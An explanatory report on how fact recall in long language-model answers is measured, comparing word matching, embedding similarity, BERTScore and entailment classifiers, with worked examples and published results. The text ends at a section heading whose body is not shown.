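# Measuring how many reference facts a long answer covers: word matching and language-model fact mapping

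## What fact recall measures and how a match can be wrong

Fact recall measures how complete a long written answer is. Someone first lists the facts that a complete answer should contain, and fact recall is the share of those facts that the answer includes. Researchers apply it mainly to the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A companion measure, factual precision, is the share of the answer's statements that a trusted source supports.

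An answer can have high factual precision and low fact recall. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was asked why English is not the official language of the United States even though every official document is in English. The model replied, correctly at the time, that the country has no official language at the federal level, but gave no reason. Its factual precision was 100% and its fact recall was 33.72%, because the reference list also included the reasons, such as the worry that an official language would exclude immigrants.

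In medicine such gaps can hurt people. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases modelled on real requests for specialist advice, then checked which actions each AI system recommended. In their simplified example of a urinary tract infection, a good plan includes a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A doctor who trusts the system is unlikely to notice an omission, because an incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive". The balance varies with the task. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports more omissions than errors overall in 29 of 30 models, but in staging, which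 establishes how far a cancer has spread, wrong decisions reached 48.2% and omitted ones only 3.1%.

### The formula and a worked case

Write F for the list of reference facts, and G for the set of generated facts, meaning the self-contained statements extracted from the model's answer. For one reference fact f, Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, write C(f, G) for the generated facts that cover it, alone or together. Fact recall is then

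R = (1/|F|) × (the number of facts f in F for which C(f, G) is not empty)

where |F| is the length of the list. Every fact counts equally here, though some variants weight facts by importance.

An answer covers a fact if it states the fact or entails it, meaning the fact must be true if the answer is. Sharing a topic with the fact is not enough. Ardestani and colleagues use the reference fact that Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*. Neither "Christopher Nolan is a filmmaker" nor a statement that he directed *Tenet* covers this fact, because both could be true even if he had not directed *Inception*.

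In an invented example, a user asks for the history of the Corrow Bridge, and the model writes: "Marta Lindqvist designed the Corrow Bridge. Work began in 1928, and it opened three years later. High water swept away its eastern pier in the spring of 1954. In 1988 the county barred lorries from it. The longest bridge in the county today is the Tessel Bridge." The reference list has five facts.

| Reference fact | What the answer offers | Covered? |
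|---|---|---|
| 1. Marta Lindqvist designed the Corrow Bridge. | The same sentence | Yes |
| 2. The Corrow Bridge opened in 1931. | A start in 1928 and an opening three years later | Yes, by two statements together |
| 3. The Corrow Bridge was the longest bridge in the county when it opened. | A remark about the longest bridge today | No |
| 4. A flood destroyed the bridge's eastern pier in 1954. | High water swept the pier away | Yes, in other words |
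| 5. The county closed the bridge to lorries in 1988 because the deck had corroded. | The ban and its year, without the reason | Only in part, so no |

The answer covers three of the five reference facts, so R = 0.6. It contains six separate statements, and if all six are true, its factual precision is 6/6, or 1.

### Why deciding coverage is the hard step

The division is simple. The difficulty is in filling in the last column of the table, most obviously because wording varies. Ardestani and colleagues construct an example from a question about influential European film directors. The generated answer has "Il Maestro" where the reference list has Federico Fellini, *Eight and a Half* for *8½*, and Richard Boleslavsky for Ryszard Boleslawski. A knowledgeable reader would recognize that each pair refers to the same person or film, even though the character strings differ.

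Fact 2 above needs two statements, and in principle any combination of generated facts might together entail a reference fact. The number of combinations doubles with every generated fact. The extraction method in *VeriFact* yields about 32 facts per answer, which have more than four billion subsets. But Ardestani and colleagues found that at most three generated facts were enough in nearly all cases, which leaves 5,488 combinations. That is still a lot to check for each reference fact, so a practical matcher has to narrow the candidates first.

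Partial statements are harder to deal with, because more searching does not help. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, calls a reference fact a nugget in its evaluations, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) defines a nugget as a fact for which an assessor can make a binary decision about whether a response contains it. People do not always find the decision binary. When Ardestani and colleagues compared their own judgements with those of three language models, one disputed answer correctly described where the town of Pittston is but left out Luzerne County, which the reference fact named. The humans accepted the match and the models rejected it. On a question of professional ethics, the reference fact had two parts, communicating value conflicts and explaining the basis of one's ideals. The answer covered only the first, and again the humans accepted the match and the models rejected it.

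On a legal question, by contrast, the models accepted a match where the humans wanted something more explicit. The reference fact was that certain workers may be unable to claim compensation for dismissal because of their illegal status, and the answer explained that the Labour Relations Act covers only legal employment. These disagreements seem to me to be about how much of a fact an answer must contain, so more careful reading would not remove them.

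An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving partial credit. Wu and colleagues give half credit when a system recommends the right drug at the wrong dose. Giving half credit for fact 5 would raise the bridge answer's score from 0.6 to 0.7. Under this report's definition of coverage, however, a partly stated fact counts as missing.

### False negatives, false positives and whose recall it is

A matcher is any procedure that decides whether an answer covers a reference fact, whether it is a person, a string comparison or a language model. A false negative is a covered fact that the matcher marks as missing. Searching the film answer for the string "Federico Fellini" produces one. A false positive is a missing fact that the matcher marks as covered. Searching the same answer for surnames would produce two. It would credit Ingmar Bergman, who is on the reference list, because the answer mentions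 his son, "Bergman Jr.", and it would credit Jean-Luc Godard, whom the answer names only as an inspiration for another director.

False negatives also occur in working benchmarks. Wu and colleagues report that their automatic language-model grader often scores an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it. Some of the omissions behind their 80% figure may be false negatives, but these are unlikely to account for most of it, because the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other. On 1,410 labels, the grader's kappa with physicians (agreement corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) was 0.804, compared with 0.784 among the physicians.

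Matchers also have a precision and a recall, and a matcher's recall is easily confused with an answer's fact recall. Matcher precision is the share of "covered" verdicts that are right. Matcher recall is the share of truly covered facts that the matcher finds. Suppose a crude word-counting matcher marks facts 1, 3 and 5 as covered in the bridge answer, since they share many words with it, and facts 2 and 4 as missing. Only one of its three "covered" verdicts is right, so its precision is 1/3. It has found one of the three facts that the answer really covers, so its recall is also 1/3. Yet it reports the correct fact recall of 3/5, because its two false matches offset its two misses. The precision and recall that Ardestani and colleagues print for each matcher measure the matcher's accuracy, not the completeness of the models' answers.

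### Turning an answer into facts

Facts must be extracted from prose before a matcher can compare them, and each must make sense without the sentences around it. "It opened three years later" has to become "The Corrow Bridge opened three years after work on it began." Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that FActScore, an earlier measure of factual precision, skipped this step and extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. That sentence alone doesn't identify whose credits they are. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, use a language model to revise the extracted statements, replacing expressions such as "he" or "the event" and splitting "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" into two statements.

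How finely to split a text into facts is a matter of judgement. Song and colleagues show that one extraction program, SAFE, produced four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a reference list included all four, an answer would get credit for four facts by making a single remark. Other sentences lose their meaning when split, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement.

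Ardestani and colleagues allow compound facts, provided that the reference list and the generated facts have the same granularity. How finely the facts are split changes the score even when the matcher makes no mistake. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) run several extraction systems on a short text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore returns two facts, while RefChecker returns four, with the date and the exclusion as separate items. An answer that gives the continent, the population and the date but leaves out the exclusion covers one of VeriScore's two facts and three of RefChecker's four, so its recall is 0.5 or 0.75 depending on the software.

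Extraction can also leave out part of a fact. In *VeriFact*, Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted, and 12.68% were incomplete. About half of those were missing a condition. One answer included a warning that gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE extracted the fall without the condition. If the reference list contains the full conditional statement, a careful matcher would reject the truncated version because it does not entail that statement, and the answer would lose credit for a fact it contained.

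One way to avoid this is to match reference facts against the answer directly, without first extracting facts from it. *Conversational Gold* (2025) describes a matcher that receives the whole answer and one reference fact at a time, and returns yes or no. This method measures only recall, whereas matching extracted facts to reference facts also measures precision.

Reference facts come in two forms. Ardestani and colleagues call a fact "split-span" when it consists of a short anchor, usually a name, and a passage of supporting evidence. For example, the anchor might be "Jean-Luc Godard" and the evidence a sentence on *À bout de souffle* and the French New Wave. A "monolithic" fact is a single free-form statement without an anchor, like most sentences in an expert's explanation. Anchors make candidates easy to find by their wording, but they can also lead to the Godard error, in which the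 name is present without the evidence.

### Counting facts without a list

Some published recall figures involve no matching at all. LongFact, a set of thousands of questions on 38 topics, comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which measures recall against a number standing for the length of response that a user prefers. If S is the number of supported facts in the answer and K is that target number, then

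recall at K = min(S/K, 1)

The bridge answer has six supported facts. With K = 5, its recall is 1, although it misses two of the five facts on the list and the irrelevant remark about the Tessel Bridge counts toward the score. With K = 12, the same answer scores 0.5. Neither score shows which facts are missing, a fault that Dejl and colleagues point out.

K is also hard to choose. Liu and colleagues argue in *VeriFact* that a single K for all questions overstates coverage on simple ones and understates it on complex ones. Song and colleagues set K separately for each domain, at the median number of facts extracted from the tested models' responses. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that this makes K depend on the models being evaluated. If every model stated fewer facts, K would also fall, and the scores could stay the same.

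Counting has the advantage that nobody needs to write a list of reference facts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in *VeriFact* that their recall is only as good as their reference facts. They expect gaps in the list to make recall look too low, because an answer gets no credit for a relevant fact that the list lacks. Gaps can also make recall look too high, because a fact missing from both the list and the answer isn't counted as an omission.

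## Matching by shared words

Lexical matchers compare characters or words, not meaning. Depending on the matcher, a fact counts as covered if the answer contains just its anchor, a long stretch of its text, or a large enough share of its words.

### Searching for the anchor

If every reference fact has an anchor, a program can search the answer for each anchor. Ardestani and colleagues call this procedure ARecall. The program converts the anchor and the generated facts to lower case, makes the spacing uniform, and counts the reference fact as covered if the anchor appears verbatim in any generated fact. It ignores the evidence attached to the anchor.

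The name originally belonged to a different measure. In *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark of questions with at least five answers each, such as who the Brooklyn Nets drafted. Their ARecall@K evaluates search systems by the share of correct answers that appear, under the usual name or an alias, anywhere in the first K passages retrieved. They call it a loose metric, because a passage can contain a name without supporting the answer. Their ERecall@K is the share of known evidence passages that appear among the first K. They score a model's answers by comparing its list of names with the correct list, again allowing aliases, and use neither recall measure for this. Searching prose for anchors can count a name mentioned only in passing, an error that scoring bare lists largely avoids.

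The film example from Ardestani and colleagues shows that matching by shared words can fail badly. The question is which directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970, and the reference list has four facts.

| Anchor and evidence | What the answer offers | ARecall's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federico Fellini: blended fantasy and autobiography, directed *8½* (1963) | "Il Maestro" directed *Eight and a Half* in the 1960s, merging imagination with personal experience | Missing | Covered |
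| Jean-Luc Godard: *À bout de souffle* (1960), a hallmark of the French New Wave | Vincenzo Caputo, a contemporary director, draws on the visual motifs of Godard's films | Covered | Missing |
| Bergman: Ingmar Bergman's introspective films of the 1960s | "Bergman Jr.", Ingmar's son, is reshaping art cinema today | Covered | Missing |
| Ryszard Boleslawski: directed *Les Misérables* | Richard Boleslavsky's 1935 *Les Misérables* has influenced many | Missing | Covered |

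ARecall gives 2/4, which matches the true fact recall only because its errors cancel, as they did for the word-counting matcher on the bridge answer. All four of its verdicts are wrong, so its matcher precision and matcher recall are both zero. The correct verdicts are a little generous, since "in the 1960s" does not entail 1963, and a strict reader might also reject the Fellini match.

### Short answers inside long ones

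The best-known version of anchor search is string exact match, from *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022), a set of 6,316 ambiguous questions with long answers. Each question has several readings, each with a short answer. String exact match is the share of a question's short answers that appear verbatim in the long answer, averaged over all questions.

One question is who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida. Its three readings are the races of 2017, 2013 and 2009, and the short answers are Rick Kriseman for the first two and Bill Foster for the third. A model wrote that Kriseman won in 2016 and Rick Baker in 2017, and then that Kriseman defeated Baker in 2017. The search finds Kriseman but not Foster, so the answer scores 2/3, even though it doesn't mention the 2013 race and gives two different winners for 2017.

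Despite such errors, the string scores ranked four systems and two groups of human writers in the same order as human checks did. Stelmakh and colleagues had people check how many readings each long answer resolved on 45 questions, while the string scores came from the whole development set. For all four systems, the string score was 2 to 13 points higher than the human one. We would expect this if the search counts names that appear without their claims, although the difference in samples may account for some of the gap.

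Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used the same search for ASQA questions in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. For QAMPARI questions, they matched each name exactly against the correct list but changed recall so that five correct names count as 100%, because users often want only a few examples. These questions have 13 answers on average, so a model can omit more than half the list and still get full recall. Their third set, "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum, had no short answers to search for, so they used an entailment model instead.

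### The longest shared run of characters

A monolithic fact has no anchor, so a program has to compare whole sentences. Ardestani and colleagues do this with a procedure they call ERecall, which has little in common with ERecall@K apart from the name. It finds the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of characters found in both the reference fact and a generated fact. It then divides the substring's length by the length of the text and credits the fact if the result exceeds a threshold. They tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8 on a sample and chose 0.4.

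The paper does not specify which text's length to divide by. The table below applies the procedure to the Corrow Bridge answer and divides by the length of the reference fact. It assumes that an extraction program has replaced "its eastern pier" with "the Corrow Bridge's eastern pier". The counts ignore letter case and final full stops but include spaces.

| Reference fact | Longest shared run | Share of the fact | Really covered? |
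|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marta Lindqvist designed the bridge | the whole sentence | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2. It opened in 1931 | "the corrow bridge opened" | 25/32 = 0.78 | Yes |
| 3. It was the county's longest bridge when it opened | "the longest bridge in the county" | 33/69 = 0.48 | No |
| 4. A flood destroyed the eastern pier in 1954 | "bridge's eastern pier in" | 26/51 = 0.51 | Yes |
| 5. The county closed it to lorries because the deck had corroded | "the county" | 11/77 = 0.14 | No |

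With the threshold at 0.4, ERecall counts the first four facts as covered and gives a recall of 0.8 instead of 0.6, because the remark about today's longest bridge is wrongly matched to a different claim. A threshold of 0.5 removes this false positive and makes all five verdicts correct. Raising the threshold further produces false negatives. At 0.6 the flood is no longer counted and recall falls to 0.4, and above 0.78 only the first fact is counted.

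The 0.5 threshold works so well here by luck. If the answer had given the opening year as 1935, it would still have shared "The Corrow Bridge opened in 193" with the reference fact, which is 31 of 32 characters, or a share of 0.97. Any threshold strict enough to reject the wrong year would also reject the fact about the flood. Even fact 2, which is correctly credited, is matched to a sentence that does not contain the year. The verdicts also depend on the extraction step. If the program had left "its eastern pier" unchanged, the share for fact 4 would have been 0.35, and the fact would have been missed at a threshold of 0.4.

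ERecall fails differently on the film example. No run of characters in the printed answer comes near 40% of any of the four facts, so ERecall would give a recall of zero. Its verdicts on Godard and Bergman would be right, while ARecall gets none right, but ERecall's score would be further from the true recall than ARecall's.

### ROUGE recall

ROUGE is a family of word-overlap measures that Lin (2004) presented for evaluating summaries. Its basic form, ROUGE-N, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

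ROUGE-N recall = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the answer) / (all n-grams of the reference)

This count can give the same score to sentences with opposite meanings. Lin gives the example of the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate contains three of the reference's four words, so ROUGE-1 is 3/4 for both. Each also contains one of the reference's three pairs of adjacent words, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 is 1/3 for both.

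A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The first candidate shares "police … the gunman" and scores 3/4, while the second shares only "the gunman" and scores 2/4. The scores now differ because of word order, but allowing gaps means that ROUGE-L can miss a negation. "Police never killed the gunman" contains all four reference words in order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 1.

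Evaluators usually compute ROUGE over a whole reference answer, which gives a single score that doesn't show whether the answer covers any particular fact. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that ROUGE-L may fail to distinguish two fluent answers that are similar in style but contain quite different information, and their results support this. A model answering from memory scored 33.5 on ROUGE-L and retrieved Wikipedia passages scored 33.8, although the passages contained 30.1% of the short answers and the model's text only 10.3%. Repeating the question eight times scored 15.3 on ROUGE-L.

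Those scores combine recall with precision, as published ROUGE-L scores often do, so they depend on answer length. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan et al., 2025) found that ROUGE-L fell as answers grew longer, so a model could lose points by adding correct material. Recall alone has the opposite bias, since adding text to an answer can never lower it.

### Why lexical matchers miss covered facts

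Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions. They found 493 answers that people accepted but that failed exact match, which requires the entire answer to equal a reference answer. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. About a tenth of the failures were explanatory answers, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Searching for the reference inside the answer fixes those, but most of the other causes of failure also affect long answers.

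Paraphrase is the most general of them. "High water swept away" and "a flood destroyed" share no content words. Paraphrase also affects short phrases, and one rejected pair in the collection was "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world".

Many people and places have aliases, which word matching can miss. "Il Maestro" for Fellini is an extreme case, but even "B. R. Ambedkar" does not match "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". Transliteration can also give one name several correct spellings, such as "Boleslawski" and "Boleslavsky".

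Numbers, dates and units can be written in many equivalent ways. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for "8 September 2010" that failed on a sentence giving a video game's release date as "September 8, 2010". A search for "1,200 metres" would likewise fail on "1.2 km". Approximations are harder to classify. People accepted "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as the same answer, but whether a fact list should allow such differences depends on what the number is for.

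Some mismatches of this kind are correct rejections. Kamalloo and colleagues attribute 15% of the failures to differences in granularity, for instance between "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date when the American flag gained its fiftieth star. If the reference fact gives only the year, an answer with the full date entails it, and a search for "1960" finds it. But if the reference fact gives the full date, a matcher measuring fact recall is right to reject an answer with only the year, because the year does not entail the full date, even though a person would accept it as a reply to the question.

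### Why they credit missing facts

False positives occur when an answer contains the anchor string but doesn't make the claim. The most obvious cause is negation. "Marta Lindqvist did not design the Corrow Bridge" contains the anchor "Marta Lindqvist", so ARecall would count the fact that she designed it as covered. Another person with the same name can also cause a false positive, as Bergman's son does in the film example, and this is more likely when the anchor is only a surname.

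The most common cause of false matches in long answers is probably that the answer mentions a name without making the claim, as with Godard. Amouyal and colleagues found many such cases when they searched Wikipedia for sentences to support their answers. Their database lists Steven Spielberg as a screenwriter of *The Goonies*, but most mentions of him on the film's page concern something else. They added an entailment model to check each sentence. In their manual analysis, this removed 70% of the false matches but also 7.5% of the correct ones.

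Wang and colleagues found few false positives when they searched language models' answers for a reference answer. But most of their questions had a single short answer, and a wrong response to such a question is unlikely to include the right name. A long answer on a broad topic mentions many people and dates in many roles, so it seems unsafe to assume that their finding holds for lists of facts.

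### What normalisation and alias lists repair

Normalisation rewrites both texts in a standard form before the comparison. The usual method for short answers, which Kamalloo and colleagues also follow, lowercases the text and deletes punctuation and articles. It turns "P-A-D-A-W-A-N" into "padawan", which matches, but it also turns "s-block" into "sblock", which still doesn't match "s block". Converting dates and units to a single format needs extra rules, and someone has to anticipate each format.

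An alias list supplies alternative names for an answer. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) took aliases from Freebase, a large database of entities, so that Sun Life Stadium could also match Joe Robbie Stadium or Land Shark Stadium. For one set of questions, this raised the average number of accepted answers from 1.74 to 13.04. The tested system's exact-match score rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions whose answers are nearly all named entities. It rose by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, which reflects real information needs, and by 0.7 on SQuAD, whose questions were written about given Wikipedia paragraphs. Ordinary phrases and numbers rarely have an entry in such a database, so an alias list does little for monolithic facts.

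Aliases are safer for comparing short answers than for searching prose. For each of the three question sets, Si and colleagues examined 50 verdicts that the aliases had changed from wrong to right, and judged at least 47 valid. They also used the aliases to find passages containing an answer, which is closer to searching a long answer for an anchor. Of 50 such passages from each set, 1 was wrong for Natural Questions, 6 for TriviaQA and 16 for SQuAD. In one case the answer was 3, its alias was "III", and the search found "the APG III system", a classification of plants. In another, the database listed "France" as an alias of Paris. Most of the SQuAD errors came from questions about a name itself. One asked for Everton football club's nickname. The answer was "the people's club", but its alias list included "Everton F. C."

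In the film example, adding aliases would make the reported score less accurate. With "Il Maestro" and "Richard Boleslavsky" on the list, ARecall now correctly counts Fellini and Boleslawski, but it still wrongly counts Godard and Bergman. The reported recall rises from 2/4 to 4/4, while the true recall remains 2/4.

Regular expressions are patterns that each match many strings, so they cover variants more compactly. One pattern can match a date in either order or a surname with optional initials. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven systems on 444 questions whose reference answers were such patterns. Scoring with the patterns ranked the systems as human assessors did, except for two versions of InstructGPT, but gave accuracies 9.9 points lower on average. A pattern can still match an answer that negates the fact or mentions it only in passing, and a person has to write a pattern for every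 fact.

### The case for lexical matching

Lexical matching takes very little computation. A program can search thousands of answers in seconds on an ordinary computer, while the staged method of Ardestani and colleagues takes 3.5 to 5 seconds per example, even though they designed it partly to save on language-model calls. Lexical matching also gives the same verdict every time for the same two texts, and anyone can trace the reason for that verdict, which is harder with a language model. If ARecall wrongly counts Godard as covered, a reader can find the sentence that contains his name and see the mistake.

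Verdicts from a language model can also change with the model and its settings. Xian and colleagues had three models compare pairs of answers. Gemini 2.0's answers beat GPT-4o's in 47% of comparisons when Gemini 2.0 was the judge, but in only about 26% when GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 was. On one dataset, changing the judge's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, moved GPT-4o from fourth place to sixth or second. Wang and colleagues note that frequent updates to commercial models prevent others from fully reproducing their results. A string-match score doesn't depend on a language model, so a researcher with the answers and the fact list can recompute it years later.

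Lexical matching can be as accurate as a language-model judge. Xian and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 343 answers to *ASQA* questions, using Spearman correlation, which is 100 when two sets of scores give the same order and near zero when they are unrelated. String exact match reached 41.4, about the same as GPT-4o at 42.0 and ahead of Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, at about 33 each. ROUGE-L reached 11.4. More detailed instructions raised GPT-4o to 55.0, so exact match had equalled it partly because the original prompt was vague. The judges also rated whole answers instead of checking facts one by one, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

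Unusual formatting can also make a judge less reliable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's verdicts agreed with people's on 93.6% of the short answers from an older system, but on only 69.5% of the long answers from Bing Chat, which contained extra material. Lexical matching agreed with people on between 80% and 90% of answers for all five systems. GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by present standards, and the comparison mainly shows that the text around a string doesn't affect whether string search finds it.

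All these results come from questions with short, nameable answers. The argument is much weaker for explanations, and ERecall found almost none of the true matches in experts' free-form answers. Ardestani and colleagues still use word overlap in their own method as a first filter that takes little compute. It picks out likely candidates for each reference fact, and a language model then checks whether they entail that fact.

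## Matching by vector similarity and trained entailment classifiers

Some matchers compare meaning without prompting a general-purpose language model. Vector similarity measures how close two texts are in a numerical space. An entailment classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled pairs of texts to predict whether one entails the other.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and the threshold

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how well two vectors a and b line up:

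cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A program embeds all the facts, finds the generated fact most similar to each reference fact, and counts the reference fact as covered if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A fact that uses the word "car" can therefore match one that uses "automobile".

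Researchers must choose the similarity threshold themselves. Ardestani and colleagues tested settings on 50 samples from each of their datasets and chose values between 0.60 and 0.65, but they use similarity only as a filter before an entailment check. *GeoRC* (2026), which compares models' reasoning about locations with an expert's, tunes its thresholds to agree with human grading.

A similarity threshold that works for one kind of text may fail on another. In *From Small to Large* (2026), language models tried to reconstruct benchmark questions, and a judge decided whether each reconstruction was correct. Accepted reconstructions had a mean similarity to the original of 0.571, and rejected ones 0.431. The models' answers to questions were shorter, and the rejected answers had a mean similarity of only 0.284. The mean for rejected text therefore differed by 0.147 between the two tasks, slightly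 more than the 0.140 difference between accepted and rejected reconstructions.

### Why related facts score high

Ardestani and colleagues warn that vector similarity can align "Nobel Prize in Literature" with "Nobel Peace Prize". The two phrases concern the same kind of event and would appear in similar sentences, so an embedding model is likely to place them close together. But a statement that someone won one prize does not entail that they won the other.

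Shared words can also raise the score. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) compares embedding scores with a judge's scores for guesses at a hidden topic. For the guess "Halo", where the topic was "Halo Effect in Marketing", the judge gave 1 and the embedding method gave 3.54. For "Pythia", where the topic was "Oracle of Delphi", the judge gave 5 and the embedding method gave only 2.73. These are among the largest disagreements, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they do show that embeddings, like lexical matching, can reward shared words and miss the same idea in different words.

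Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other 5%. A model passed if it placed the right answer closer to the question. Across 13 models and 18 number formats, average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Models built on large language models averaged 0.56 and older ones 0.51. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly 0.5.

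This test is harder than matching facts in one respect, because the model has to represent which number is larger. It also excluded dates. If a generated fact repeats a reference fact word for word, their cosine similarity is 1, and changing the year lowers it at least a little. But when the wording also differs, a correct paraphrase may score lower than a near-copy with the wrong year, and no threshold would then accept the paraphrase and reject the near-copy.

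### Why long facts score low

A single vector has to represent everything in a text, so additional material can pull it away from the part that matters. Suppose a model embeds a text by averaging the vectors of its clauses, and a generated fact contains the reference fact plus some unrelated clauses. If there are n clauses in all, each with a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, then

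cos(reference fact, generated fact) = 1/√n

The similarity is 1 for a sentence with one clause, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. At a threshold of 0.60, the matcher would miss a fact stated in full in a three-clause sentence. Clauses in a real sentence usually share a topic, so the drop would be smaller.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) showed this effect in search systems that use embeddings. They paired each of 250 questions with a sentence containing the answer. The systems scored the sentence higher alone than when the rest of its document followed. For instance, a question about which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to matched the text less well when a description of the episode's plot followed the answer.

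In a harsher test, eight systems chose between two texts. One repeated the name in the question but lacked the answer, while the other contained the answer among eight unrelated sentences. No system preferred the text with the answer in more than 8% of cases. This is the Godard error again, made worse by the unrelated sentences. The experiments compare questions with documents, not facts with facts, but they are a good reason to split an answer into short facts before embedding it.

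### BERTScore recall

BERTScore avoids squeezing a whole text into one vector. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for evaluating machine translation and image captions. It uses a language model called BERT, or a relative of it, to give each token (a word or piece of a word) a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. If the reference x has tokens xᵢ and the candidate y has tokens yⱼ, then

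BERTScore recall = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The metric pairs each reference token with its most similar candidate token and averages those similarities. The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" can score well against the reference "people like foreign cars", even though they share only the word "cars".

Averaging hides small but decisive differences. Suppose the reference fact is that the Corrow Bridge opened in 1931, and a candidate gives 1935. If each word is one token, five of the six match perfectly. If the two years have a similarity of 0.8, recall is 5.8/6, or about 0.97. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. This would give the year more influence, but the two years would still have similar vectors.

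The scores also fall in a narrow range, which makes a threshold hard to choose. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale them by computing the average score b for a million pairs of random sentences and replacing each score R with (R − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.4. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of candidates, so a wrong year that outscored a paraphrase would still outscore it.

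### Entailment classifiers

Entailment classifiers test whether one text follows from another, rather than how similar they are. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) defines the terms of this task, which is called natural language inference. The classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis. It assigns the label "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise conflicts with it, and "neutral" if neither holds. For fact recall, the premise comes from the answer and the hypothesis is the reference fact.

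| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| High water swept away the Corrow Bridge's eastern pier in the spring of 1954. | A flood destroyed the bridge's eastern pier in 1954. | Entailment |
| The county barred lorries from the Corrow Bridge in 1988. | The county closed the bridge to lorries in 1988 because the deck had corroded. | Neutral |
| The Corrow Bridge opened in 1935. | The Corrow Bridge opened in 1931. | Contradiction |

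Only "entailment" counts as coverage, and the label depends on which text is the premise. Swapping the premise and hypothesis in the second row would change the correct label to "entailment", because the longer statement includes the ban. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish an answer that omits the reason from one that adds it.

The classifier outputs a probability for each label. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that sentences with entailment probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 would both get the label "entailment", although they provide very different amounts of support. It therefore keeps the probabilities when combining evidence from several sentences.

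### Claim recall in ALCE

ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues for answers with citations, uses an entailment classifier to measure recall on "how" and "why" questions. Each question came with a long human answer but no list of facts, so the researchers used InstructGPT to write three short claims from each human answer. TRUE, a classifier with 11 billion parameters, then tested whether the evaluated model's answer entailed each claim. Claim recall is the share of claims that the answer entails.

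The trick of returning the top search result as the answer scored almost as well as ChatGPT on ROUGE-L (19.1 versus 20.6) but much worse on claim recall (3.0% versus 12.0%).

Gao and colleagues checked 120 claims from 40 answers by hand. They judged 112 of the claims relevant and faithful to the human answer, and TRUE's coverage verdicts matched their own 80.0% of the time. No system's claim recall exceeded 19% in their main results for these questions. If the true share of covered claims in the sample was similar, a matcher that marked every claim as missing would also have been right about 80% of the time.

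ALCE's code also cuts off each answer at a line break, because some models of the time went on to produce irrelevant text. This rule would discard most of a current model's multi-paragraph answer and make recall look too low.

### Long premises, lost context and dates

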